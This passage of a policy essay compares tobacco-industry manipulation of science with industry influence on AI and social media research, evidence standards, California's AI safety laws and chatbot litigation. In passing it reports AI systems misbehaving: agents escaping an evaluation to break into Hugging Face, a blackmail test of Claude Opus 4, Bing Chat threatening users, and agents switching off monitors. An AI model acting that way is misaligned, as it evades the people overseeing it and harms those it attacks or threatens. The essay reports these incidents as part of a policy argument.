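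Industry scientists sometimes find suspicion of their work insulting. Three of them wrote in 2016 that it was "completely irrational", because scientists in companies, government and universities come from the same laboratories and training. This is a fair defence of the individuals, but the cardiologists also had similar training, and companies could still skew the field by choosing among them.

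Tobacco companies selected topics as well as methods. They supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because evidence of another cause helped them obscure the role of smoking. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research ran two programmes. Outside scientists reviewed the first, and 70% of its projects concerned air pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives chose the projects in the second. Almost two thirds of these concerned secondhand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed rather than how it affected their health.

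Some of the bias in tobacco research was less innocent. One study from the center concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses used it to argue against smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee found that the study included altered and fabricated data.

AI research seems open to industrial selection because its methods are unsettled. One researcher may ask a model a dangerous question once and record whether it refuses. Another may give the model tools, a long task and hundreds of attempts. Both approaches are reasonable, but the second will usually find more alarming behavior. A company that wanted reassuring results could fund the first researcher without interfering with either one's work.

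### True results that mislead

Companies can also mislead people by choosing which results to publicise. Suppose a study of a product points to harm with probability 0.6 if the product is harmful and 0.4 if it is not. A reader starts out thinking the product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. By Bayes' rule, each study that points to harm multiplies the reader's odds that the product is harmful by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each study that finds no harm (a null result) divides them by 1.5.

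Six of ten independent studies find harm and four do not. The two extra harm results raise the odds of harm from even to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The company then runs ten equally good studies of its own, which also split 6 to 4, but publicises only the four null results. The reader has now seen 6 results for harm and 8 against.

| What the reader has seen | Harm results | Null results | Probability of harm |
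|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The independent studies | 6 | 4 | 69% |
| Those plus the company's four null results | 6 | 8 | 31% |
| Those plus all ten of the company's studies | 12 | 8 | 84% |

The company has lowered the reader's estimate of the probability of harm from 69% to 31% using only true results from sound studies. Publishing all the results would have raised it to 84%. A reader who knew that the company had run ten studies could correct for this by inferring that the six missing ones pointed to harm. This is a good argument for requiring companies to register studies before they start.

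*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this practice "biased production". It uses "selective sharing" only when a company promotes other scientists' results, which can work just as well and costs much less. For example, a busy official has read only five of the ten independent studies, three that found harm and two that did not, and so puts the chance of harm at 60%. If the company sends the official the other two null results, the chance falls to 40%. The company has not paid for any research, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry science.

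In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a group of scientists tests which of two actions works better, and policymakers learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and shows policymakers only those that favour the worse action. Often the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they consulted more scientists or if the real difference between the actions was larger. But they often did worse when there were more scientists and each policymaker still consulted the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to show them.

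Small studies are more likely than large ones to mislead by chance. If one treatment works 55% of the time and another 50%, about 26% of ten-patient trials of the better one will have fewer than five successes. Fewer than one in a thousand trials with 1,000 patients will show a success rate below 50%. A propagandist who can pay for 1,000 observations therefore does best to split them into as many small studies as possible and withhold the results that favor the better treatment. At the extreme, the propagandist runs 1,000 studies of one patient each and publishes only the roughly 450 failures.

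The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, a test of 20 runs has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. A company that ran three such tests would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. With 200 runs per test, a clean result is almost impossible. AI tests are often cheap to repeat, which makes it easy for a company to publish only the clean results but also helps outsiders check them once the model is on sale.

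Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side. Readers still reached the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported every result, and the tobacco companies wanted a delay.

A model like this shows what could happen if people take each result at face value. Real officials may discount a study they get from a lobbyist, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could learn to account for evidence being filtered. They accept that simulations alone cannot show that the tobacco companies changed public opinion this way, and their case that the companies did also relies on the historical record.

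### Technology money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at how many academics have financial ties to large technology companies. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's programme for recruiting scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

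The table covers professors whose ties could be determined. Direct funding means a grant or award to the professor. A financial tie also includes money for a doctorate or an early research post, and any past work for a company, even an internship.

| Group | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267 professors) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
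| Those with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The first figure is uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether 118 of the 267 professors had direct funding. The true share would be 29% if none of the 118 had it and 73% if all of them did.

The figure of 32 out of 33 is the easiest to over-read, because it counts a professor who spent a summer at Google as a student together with one who runs a laboratory on Google's money. Direct funding is a better measure of current pressure, and the share who received it is 58% both in the ethics group and among AI researchers in general. The companies may have been paying for AI research with no special interest in its critics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they saw this possible confounder.

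From the tobacco documents they take four goals that a company can pursue by funding universities:

- to look socially responsible;
- to influence what the universities do and the events they hold;
- to influence which questions individual scientists ask;
- to find receptive academics whom it can use.

They then look for similar behaviour by technology companies. On the first goal, Google has publicised how many papers on responsible AI it has released, much as the tobacco companies publicised the output of their research council. On the second, from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with present or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured four heads of AI from big banks.

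The evidence on the third goal is more direct. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told some of its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain subjects. But those scientists were employees, and Abdalla and Abdalla only suggest that grants to outside academics may go through similar checks. On the fourth goal, a former member of Google's policy staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google had denied that a wish to influence policy drove its academic partnerships in any way.

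Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies intend any of this, because they could not prove it without internal company documents. They also acknowledge that the four elite universities they studied may not be typical, and that the analogy is imperfect because many people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because a death from lung cancer is much easier to identify than damage to a democracy. They say they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might influence honest academics. The comparison may get a complacent reader's attention, but disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google.

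Their figures describe professors, and counting papers gives a much smaller number. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, and that public and non-profit bodies remained the main supporters. The two results are compatible because a professor who won one Google award in 2012 counts as funded for good, but may have written a hundred papers since then on government grants. The 9% also leaves out much of what companies contribute, such as research by their own staff. The higher citation impact reported in the title suggests that these papers have more influence than their number implies, though they may be cited more because companies fund well-equipped laboratories that already do good work.

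Social media research appears to have closer ties to companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found discernible industry ties in half of the work it examined, and calls this a lower bound because authors often fail to disclose their ties. It also found that research with industry ties leans towards certain topics, which is what industrial selection would produce. But the same pattern could arise if companies only share the data needed for some questions, or if researchers interested in those questions are more willing to work with companies.

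### Thresholds, timing and permission

A study's results depend partly on choices that readers rarely notice, such as the threshold for calling a result statistically significant. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a looser 0.1 in a study of whether Facebook benefits well-being, but the usual 0.05 in studies of whether it increases voter turnout.

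Meta and academics used a stricter standard in their joint studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election. In one study, people left Facebook for a time and their votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, well below the usual threshold. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely, so they applied a correction. This raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Under the looser threshold in the well-being study, even the corrected figure would have counted as evidence that Facebook changes how people vote.

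The correction was good practice, and the academics in the election project may have insisted on it. The two studies also had different authors and designs, so the comparison does not show that anyone chose a threshold to protect Meta. But a reader who compares only the headlines will conclude that Facebook improves well-being and does not affect votes, partly because the studies used different thresholds. Researchers could avoid this by using the same standard for benefits and harms.

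The length of an experiment can matter even more. Almost everyone already uses social media, so researchers commonly ask people to give it up for a few weeks and look for changes. If harm builds up over years, a few weeks may not reverse it. A person who leaves Facebook also still lives among people who use it, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare to being the only non-smoker in an office full of smokers. A null result from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the platform is harmless.

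While the 2020 experiments were running, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content people saw on Facebook. The company had good reason to do this before a tense election. But the published paper did not mention the measures, so peer reviewers could not take into account that the study had tested a version of Facebook with less harmful content than usual.

The academics on that project had considerable freedom, but Meta had to approve every experiment. The project had appointed an outside observer, who called the arrangement "independence by permission". Researchers need similar permission to study a company's unreleased AI model.

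Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that technology companies also draw attention to users and away from products. Meta researchers, for example, argued that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to cause polarisation. Companies have also paid for research on "nudges", small prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories. Some nudges work, but if most of the money goes to studying users, we will learn little about how the product contributes to these problems, even if every study is right. This focus on users is the closest parallel to the tobacco council's preference for studies of the basic biology of cancer.

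### Five missing affiliations

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the 2024 article led by Rishi Bommasani, did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Casper and colleagues identify the five as Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all companies that future AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name those authors or their affiliations.

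The omission was a failure, because a legislator who reads that 17 academics want strong evidence before committing to rules might take the advice differently after learning that some of them founded AI companies. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden". Company founders are usually publicly known, and anyone who searched for the authors' names could have found most of these positions. The omission seems at least as likely to have been careless as deliberate.

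The article's recommendations don't show whether the ties influenced it. A high standard of evidence for strict rules would suit AI companies, but the incident reporting and adversarial testing it also recommended would cost them money. The founders may have held the same views before they founded anything. Casper and colleagues' criticism of the article's vague research milestones would be just as good if none of the 17 authors had company ties.

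Poor disclosure is common in research on technology. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received awards or fellowships from the company, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's money. The comparison is only suggestive, because it sets a count of people against a count of publications. Some authors disclosed industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests, which is stronger evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that many researchers in the field do not regard company money as a conflict, and that these authors did not mean to deceive anyone.

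### What the companies' defenders can say

Keeping company money out of AI research entirely would greatly hinder the research, because frontier AI companies own the most capable models and much of the computing power needed to study them. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so a researcher who wants to do good may have to accept a conflict of interest. They want laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. They also suggest separating AI ethics from computer science departments, which could go on taking company money for technical work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation either, because collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise and helps their ideas reach products.

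A second defence is that company researchers produce much of the evidence that AI is dangerous, such as Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude Opus 4. The tobacco companies' research council mostly avoided studying whether cigarettes cause disease, so the comparison with tobacco fails in this respect.

AI companies' money may still influence research. If the companies gain from seeming to have dangerously powerful products, as some critics believe, they may be glad to publish evidence of future catastrophe. Research on harms that a company might have to pay for now, or that make its product unpopular, is a harder test of its openness. The complaints surrounding Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI, for example, concerned research on AI and jobs. A company could be candid about rogue agents but evasive about unemployment, and a count that combined all risks would not show this difference.

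Companies' defenders also point out that other funders have opinions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for a large share of AI safety research outside the companies, and it entered the field because it thought the danger was serious. Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry, expects any interest group to choose and interpret evidence to fit its position, and expects public health groups to stress harm. Industrial selection requires only a funder with a preference. If a philanthropy mostly supports researchers whose tests are good at provoking bad behaviour, the field will find more bad behaviour, even if all of those researchers are honest.

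A philanthropy still differs from a company. It does not usually lose money if a study finds that AI is safe, and it does not control access to the models. But their interests can overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Grant-making staff and researchers may also have built their careers on the belief that the danger is real. It makes sense to ask researchers to disclose philanthropic money as well as company money, and to read results funded by either with the same care.

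### Comparing conclusions by funder

None of these studies of technology research tests whether company ties predict conclusions about AI risk, as Barnes and Bero did for secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors' ties but did not compare the conclusions of professors with and without them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* compares how often papers are cited. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* covers topics and disclosure in a neighbouring field. These studies show that company money could bend research on AI risk, but not whether it has or in which direction.

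A direct comparison seems feasible. Researchers could collect several hundred reviews and policy articles on AI risk and remove the authors' names. Readers unaware of the funding would record how serious a particular risk is according to each article. Others would separately trace the authors' grants, jobs, shares and free computing time, including support from philanthropies. The analysis would adjust for quality, date and type of risk, as Barnes and Bero's did.

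The competing views of the industry predict different results. If AI companies are manufacturing doubt, authors with company ties should rate every danger that threatens sales lower than other authors do. If the companies exaggerate distant dangers to distract from present ones, these authors should rate the danger of extinction higher than others do, and the dangers of discrimination and job losses lower. If the doubt is mostly honest, company ties should make little difference among authors with similar fields and training.

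Finding a comparison group could be difficult. If nearly everyone who writes on AI ethics has some tie to a technology company, as 32 of the 33 professors did, the researchers would have to compare degrees of involvement, such as current funding against a long-past internship. Of the 33 professors, 19 had received direct funding and 14 had not. A similar split in a larger sample would allow a comparison.

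The results would also be harder to interpret than those for tobacco. We now know that secondhand smoke is harmful, so we know which side of Barnes and Bero's comparison was wrong. If company-funded authors were less worried about AI than philanthropy-funded ones, at least one group would probably be biased towards its funder's views, but we could not tell which from the count. It would help to follow the same authors over time. If an author's estimate of the danger fell soon after they received a company grant, that would be better evidence that money changes minds than if they had never been worried. But even if no author ever changed position, companies could still have biased the field by choosing whom to fund.

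## How much proof should come before action?

Even with perfectly unbiased research, lawmakers would still have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. A careful scientist in 1954 could have thought that cigarettes were not yet proven to cause lung cancer, but that the evidence was good enough to justify a warning on the packet. The tobacco companies merged the decision about when to act with the question of whether smoking causes disease. They demanded proof without saying how much would be enough, as if an open scientific question meant that nobody should do anything.

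People often demand evidence about AI disasters that have never happened. This demand is less obviously evasive than the tobacco companies' was, because there may be no danger to find. But it is also harder to meet, because evidence of a real danger might not appear until it is too late.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs $1, the harm it guards against would cost $100, and the precaution halves the chance of that harm. If the chance is *p* without the precaution, the precaution reduces the average loss from 100*p* dollars to 50*p* dollars. The saving of 50*p* dollars is more than the $1 cost when *p* is above 2%. Spending $1 saves an average of $5 if the chance of harm is 10%, but only $0.50 if it is 1%.

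The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent if the harm were otherwise certain. It moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Cost of precaution | Cost of harm | Cut in the risk | Precaution pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.02% |

Scientists want to keep false claims out of the textbooks and can usually wait for another study, so they require strong proof regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. A government can't wait in the same way, because doing nothing is also a decision. By this reasoning, a packet warning made sense well before 1964, even for someone who thought Fisher was probably right about the gene, as long as the warning was cheap and persuaded some smokers to quit.

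The calculation helps much less when people disagree about *p*. If one expert puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and another at 10%, the first should reject the precaution and the second should accept it, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. An official who trusts them equally gets an average of 5.25% and takes the precaution. The official would reach the 2% threshold by giving the more worried expert only 16% of the weight, but the calculation doesn't determine what the weights should be.

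To block the precaution, a company with a stake in the decision only has to move the official's estimate from 5% to just under 2%. It doesn't have to persuade the official that its product is safe. People who want the precaution can cheat too, by inflating the harm. If they count the harm as 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.0002%, and almost any frightening story would justify the precaution. A fair calculation also has to include any harm the precaution might do.

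### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

In their 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy, Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some risks.

Part of the problem is what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched this behaviour but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it. Other developers could have learned from such a report.

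Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits in ways that are difficult to detect. Standard tests can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general capability.

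Researchers' backgrounds can also affect which harms they look for. Most AI researchers are English-speaking men, and AI ethics in the West concentrates on race and gender, so tests designed there may miss prejudice about caste, religion or region in India. Researchers also tend to have benefited from technology. An analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more discussion of performance than of users' rights or ethical principles. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a popular article making a similar case, reports that only 2% of the papers mentioned any possible harm. A low figure is partly to be expected, since a paper on training a model faster has little reason to discuss harm.

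Casper and colleagues also point to industry's role in AI research, noting that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

These are good reasons to think that researchers have studied some dangers too little, but they do not show that those dangers are large. Funders worried about catastrophe can also skew the field the other way, toward overstating risk.

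### Three quotations and a confession

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the missing subjects of three quotations. One is from the cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to wait for "reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. In another, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress argued in 2024 that the risks from AI might justify a California bill, but that "current evidence suggests otherwise". In the third, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

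The three passages sound alike partly because Casper and colleagues chose them and blanked out the subjects. Almost any request for caution before acting would fit the same pattern, including requests that turned out to be right. In 1977, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The diet food industry, which had a financial motive to oppose the ban, made the familiar objection that the evidence was too weak. Researchers later found that saccharin caused the cancers in a way that does not apply to humans, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens.

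So the quotations show only that we can't reliably infer people's motives from their calls for more evidence. Casper and colleagues partly agree, since they warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as one group. Their stronger argument is that such calls can delay action whatever the speaker intends.

S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign of denial but later broke with it. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He added that such a demand is usually how the guilty first react, and that governments should act on whatever is reasonable in the circumstances.

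Green knew from the inside how a company uses such demands, so he is a valuable witness about tobacco. But "always" is too strong, because some demands for better data on smoking came from honest critics and improved the research. His last point is the most convincing, because what is reasonable depends on what could be lost by acting and by waiting, as in the example above.

### Rules that produce evidence

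Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a developer may build or release, while process regulation governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to document, test and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring packets to list their nutritional content is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that the less we know, the more we need process regulation, because it produces information.

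They list 15 goals of this kind:

1. Governments set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate models.
2. Developers register their frontier models with the government.
3. They document each model's intended uses, behaviour and scale.
4. They assess its risks and report the results.
5. An independent body also assesses the risks.
6. Developers publish plans for reducing risks to society.
7. They monitor models after release and report what they find.
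8. They describe their security measures in general terms.
9. They document how much computing power they use, and where.
10. They document any procedures for shutting a model down.
11. The public can read redacted versions of these documents, and regulators can read them in full.
12. Courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
13. Developers label content that AI has produced.
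14. The law protects and rewards whistleblowers.
15. Developers report serious incidents promptly.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and partly adopted five. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one, the institute.

The decision example shows why this could work. If the chance of harm is 1%, the precaution that costs 1 is not worth taking. Suppose, though, that a reporting rule costing 0.1 would reveal in time whether the harm was coming. In 1 case in 100, the government would learn that it was, take the precaution, and save 50 − 1 = 49. On average the rule is worth 0.49, nearly five times what it costs. Real rules give less clear warnings, and a rule that could never change a decision would be worth nothing, but an inquiry can easily be justified even when the danger is too uncertain to justify a ban.

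Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 requirements would burden developers. They say that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. This is a fair reply for those three rich companies, but it is less convincing for a smaller developer that has promised nothing and has no compliance department. Casper and colleagues also defend rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power or spending, which would spare most small companies, and they call the harm of some misplaced paperwork practically negligible. The harm may be negligible when a developer has to register a model, but not when it has to undergo an outside audit.

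The other objection is that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if they do, it will be because the new information persuaded lawmakers, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. I mostly agree, but lawmakers can also overreact to one alarming test result taken out of context.

Lawsuits give companies a reason to write less down, and Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive. If every developer must keep records that courts can compare, a company with careless practices will look worse than its rivals. But it is easier to make a company record what it finds than to make it search thoroughly for problems. A company could comply by carefully documenting weak tests, and a regulator without its own experts might mistake the paperwork for safety.

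### California's two laws

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by researchers under Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says AI changes so fast that an early response may lock in bad policies, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. California has faced this dilemma twice.

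California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, pay for yearly outside audits, and keep a way to shut the models down. Eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Most of the bill regulated companies' processes, but it would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It was more reasonable to demand stronger evidence for this ban than for the audits.

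Newsom asked for expert advice in the same month, which led to the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, used the report's recommendations to write a milder one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 regulates process almost exclusively. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, but the law sets no particular standards for either, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

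Supporters and critics agree that California's AI law is narrow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises it for addressing demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them.

SB 53 had its first big test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and these agents had escaped from an evaluation. The public learned the details because OpenAI, on its own terms, released them and let in outside investigators. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards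 and could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May.

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, so it is a serious failure that the law required no report of an event that changed many people's minds about AI risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still call it a critical first step, and say that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Their report discloses that some of the people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI.

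Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible but impossible to check, and a yearly audit might easily have missed an attack that lasted two and a half days. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another member of Congress who opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna argued that the federal government should be the one to regulate. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53.

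Newsom has moved a long way since the veto. In September 2026 he issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had rejected (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his administration recommended compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also wants authority to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are only recommendations so far, but several are substantive.

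The recommendations followed a series of real incidents, which is how Casper and colleagues say stricter rules should arise. An opponent of process rules could still call this the slippery slope. The most influential evidence also did not come from the process rule, which is awkward for Casper and colleagues' argument.

### Causation in court

A court can't leave a question open until scientists agree, so it has its own standards of proof. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Someone who says a product made them ill usually has to prove both general causation, which means that the product can cause that kind of illness, and specific causation, which means that it did so in this person. In a California case on heavy metals in baby food, the *Cantabrana Baby Food Lawsuit Sargon Order* required expert testimony on both and described a duty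 to exclude opinions based on "a leap of logic or conjecture".

Relative risk can be used to estimate how likely it is that a product caused one person's illness. If smokers get lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, about nine in ten cases among smokers would not have happened without smoking. For an average smoker with lung cancer, smoking was therefore about 90% likely to be the cause. The formula is (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the relative risk. It gives 50% when *R* is 2, and only 17% for the EPA's figure of 1.2 for secondhand smoke. A product with a low relative risk can therefore kill many people even though hardly any victim's case could be proved from statistics alone.

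Both kinds of causation came up in the first trial over social media addiction, in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman the court called K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Meta and Google first attacked general causation by asking Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude the plaintiffs' experts. The companies' lawyers indicated that excluding them could end hundreds of cases, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*. Kuhl let 10 of the 11 testify, as Bronstad (2025) reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. She found their methods reliable enough for a jury to hear, without finding that their conclusions were correct.

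Kayser-Bril compares the companies' defence to the tobacco industry's because their experts called the evidence too weak. But much of the defence at trial was about this one plaintiff. Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer acknowledged that many mental health professionals believe in social media addiction, then pointed out that three such professionals had treated her and never diagnosed her with it. *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff's Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist hired by the companies, blamed genetics and outside stresses. Her argument resembles Fisher's about a gene, but Fisher was trying to explain the link between smoking and cancer across whole populations. A troubled family is an obvious alternative explanation for one young woman's distress, and any competent defence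 would raise it.

The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent and whether their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It did not have to find that social media was the only cause. In March it found against both companies on both questions, and awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million to punish the companies. Kuhl refused a new trial, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

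The jurors also saw internal messages, including one in which an Instagram employee called the staff "basically pushers". The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, drew a direct parallel with tobacco, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026). Such messages are good evidence of what employees believed and whether the company was careless, but much weaker evidence that the product harmed K.G.M., because an employee's joke in a chat doesn't test the product's effects.

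Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm raise the same issues. Stan reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026. In one of the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The last point resembles the tobacco companies' habit of blaming the customer. The first two bear on specific causation, and a jury would need to weigh them.

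When the mother of a 14-year-old sued Character.AI over his suicide, the company argued instead that its chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground in May 2025, and the company later settled, so no jury decided what had caused the death.

Plaintiffs in these chatbot cases have a kind of evidence that smokers never had, a log of what the chatbot told the user and when. No such record exists of how a particular tumour began. But the log can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, so causation can be hard to prove even when the transcript is appalling.

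### When there is nothing to count

Most of Hill's viewpoints apply only to harms that have happened many times, so they can't be applied to human extinction. They might not apply to a smaller AI disaster either, since it could be the first of its kind.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the danger with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure rate of 28%.

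But the example also shows that evidence can exist before the first disaster. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, and on the night before the explosion some of them argued against launching. Their managers had this evidence as well as the record of successful flights, but discounted it. For AI, the closest equivalents are incidents in which agents escape from a test or switch off a monitor without doing much damage. A rule that requires 50 deaths before action would miss most of these incidents.

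People will still disagree about how a small AI failure might grow into a large one, and a successful precaution won't settle the argument. Researchers could measure how much smokers' risk of lung cancer fell after they quit. If a government imposes a precaution against an AI catastrophe and none follows, the precaution may have worked, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

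## Does the industry act as one?

The tobacco strategy depended on rival companies taking the same public position, as they agreed to do in 1953 and again in Operation Berkshire. AI companies have no shared position. By late 2026, some of the largest were asking for binding limits on themselves, others said little about the dangers of AI, and investors in one company were paying to defeat a politician who had written an AI safety law. Such disagreement among companies doesn't guarantee that a law regulating them will succeed.

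### Where the companies stand

Anthropic asks for the most regulation. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. It wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since moved in the same direction. VandeHei and Allen count both among the companies that called on 30 November for strict limits, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of their column, adds Microsoft. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement of May 2023, but a month later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon.

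Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". That month, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign.

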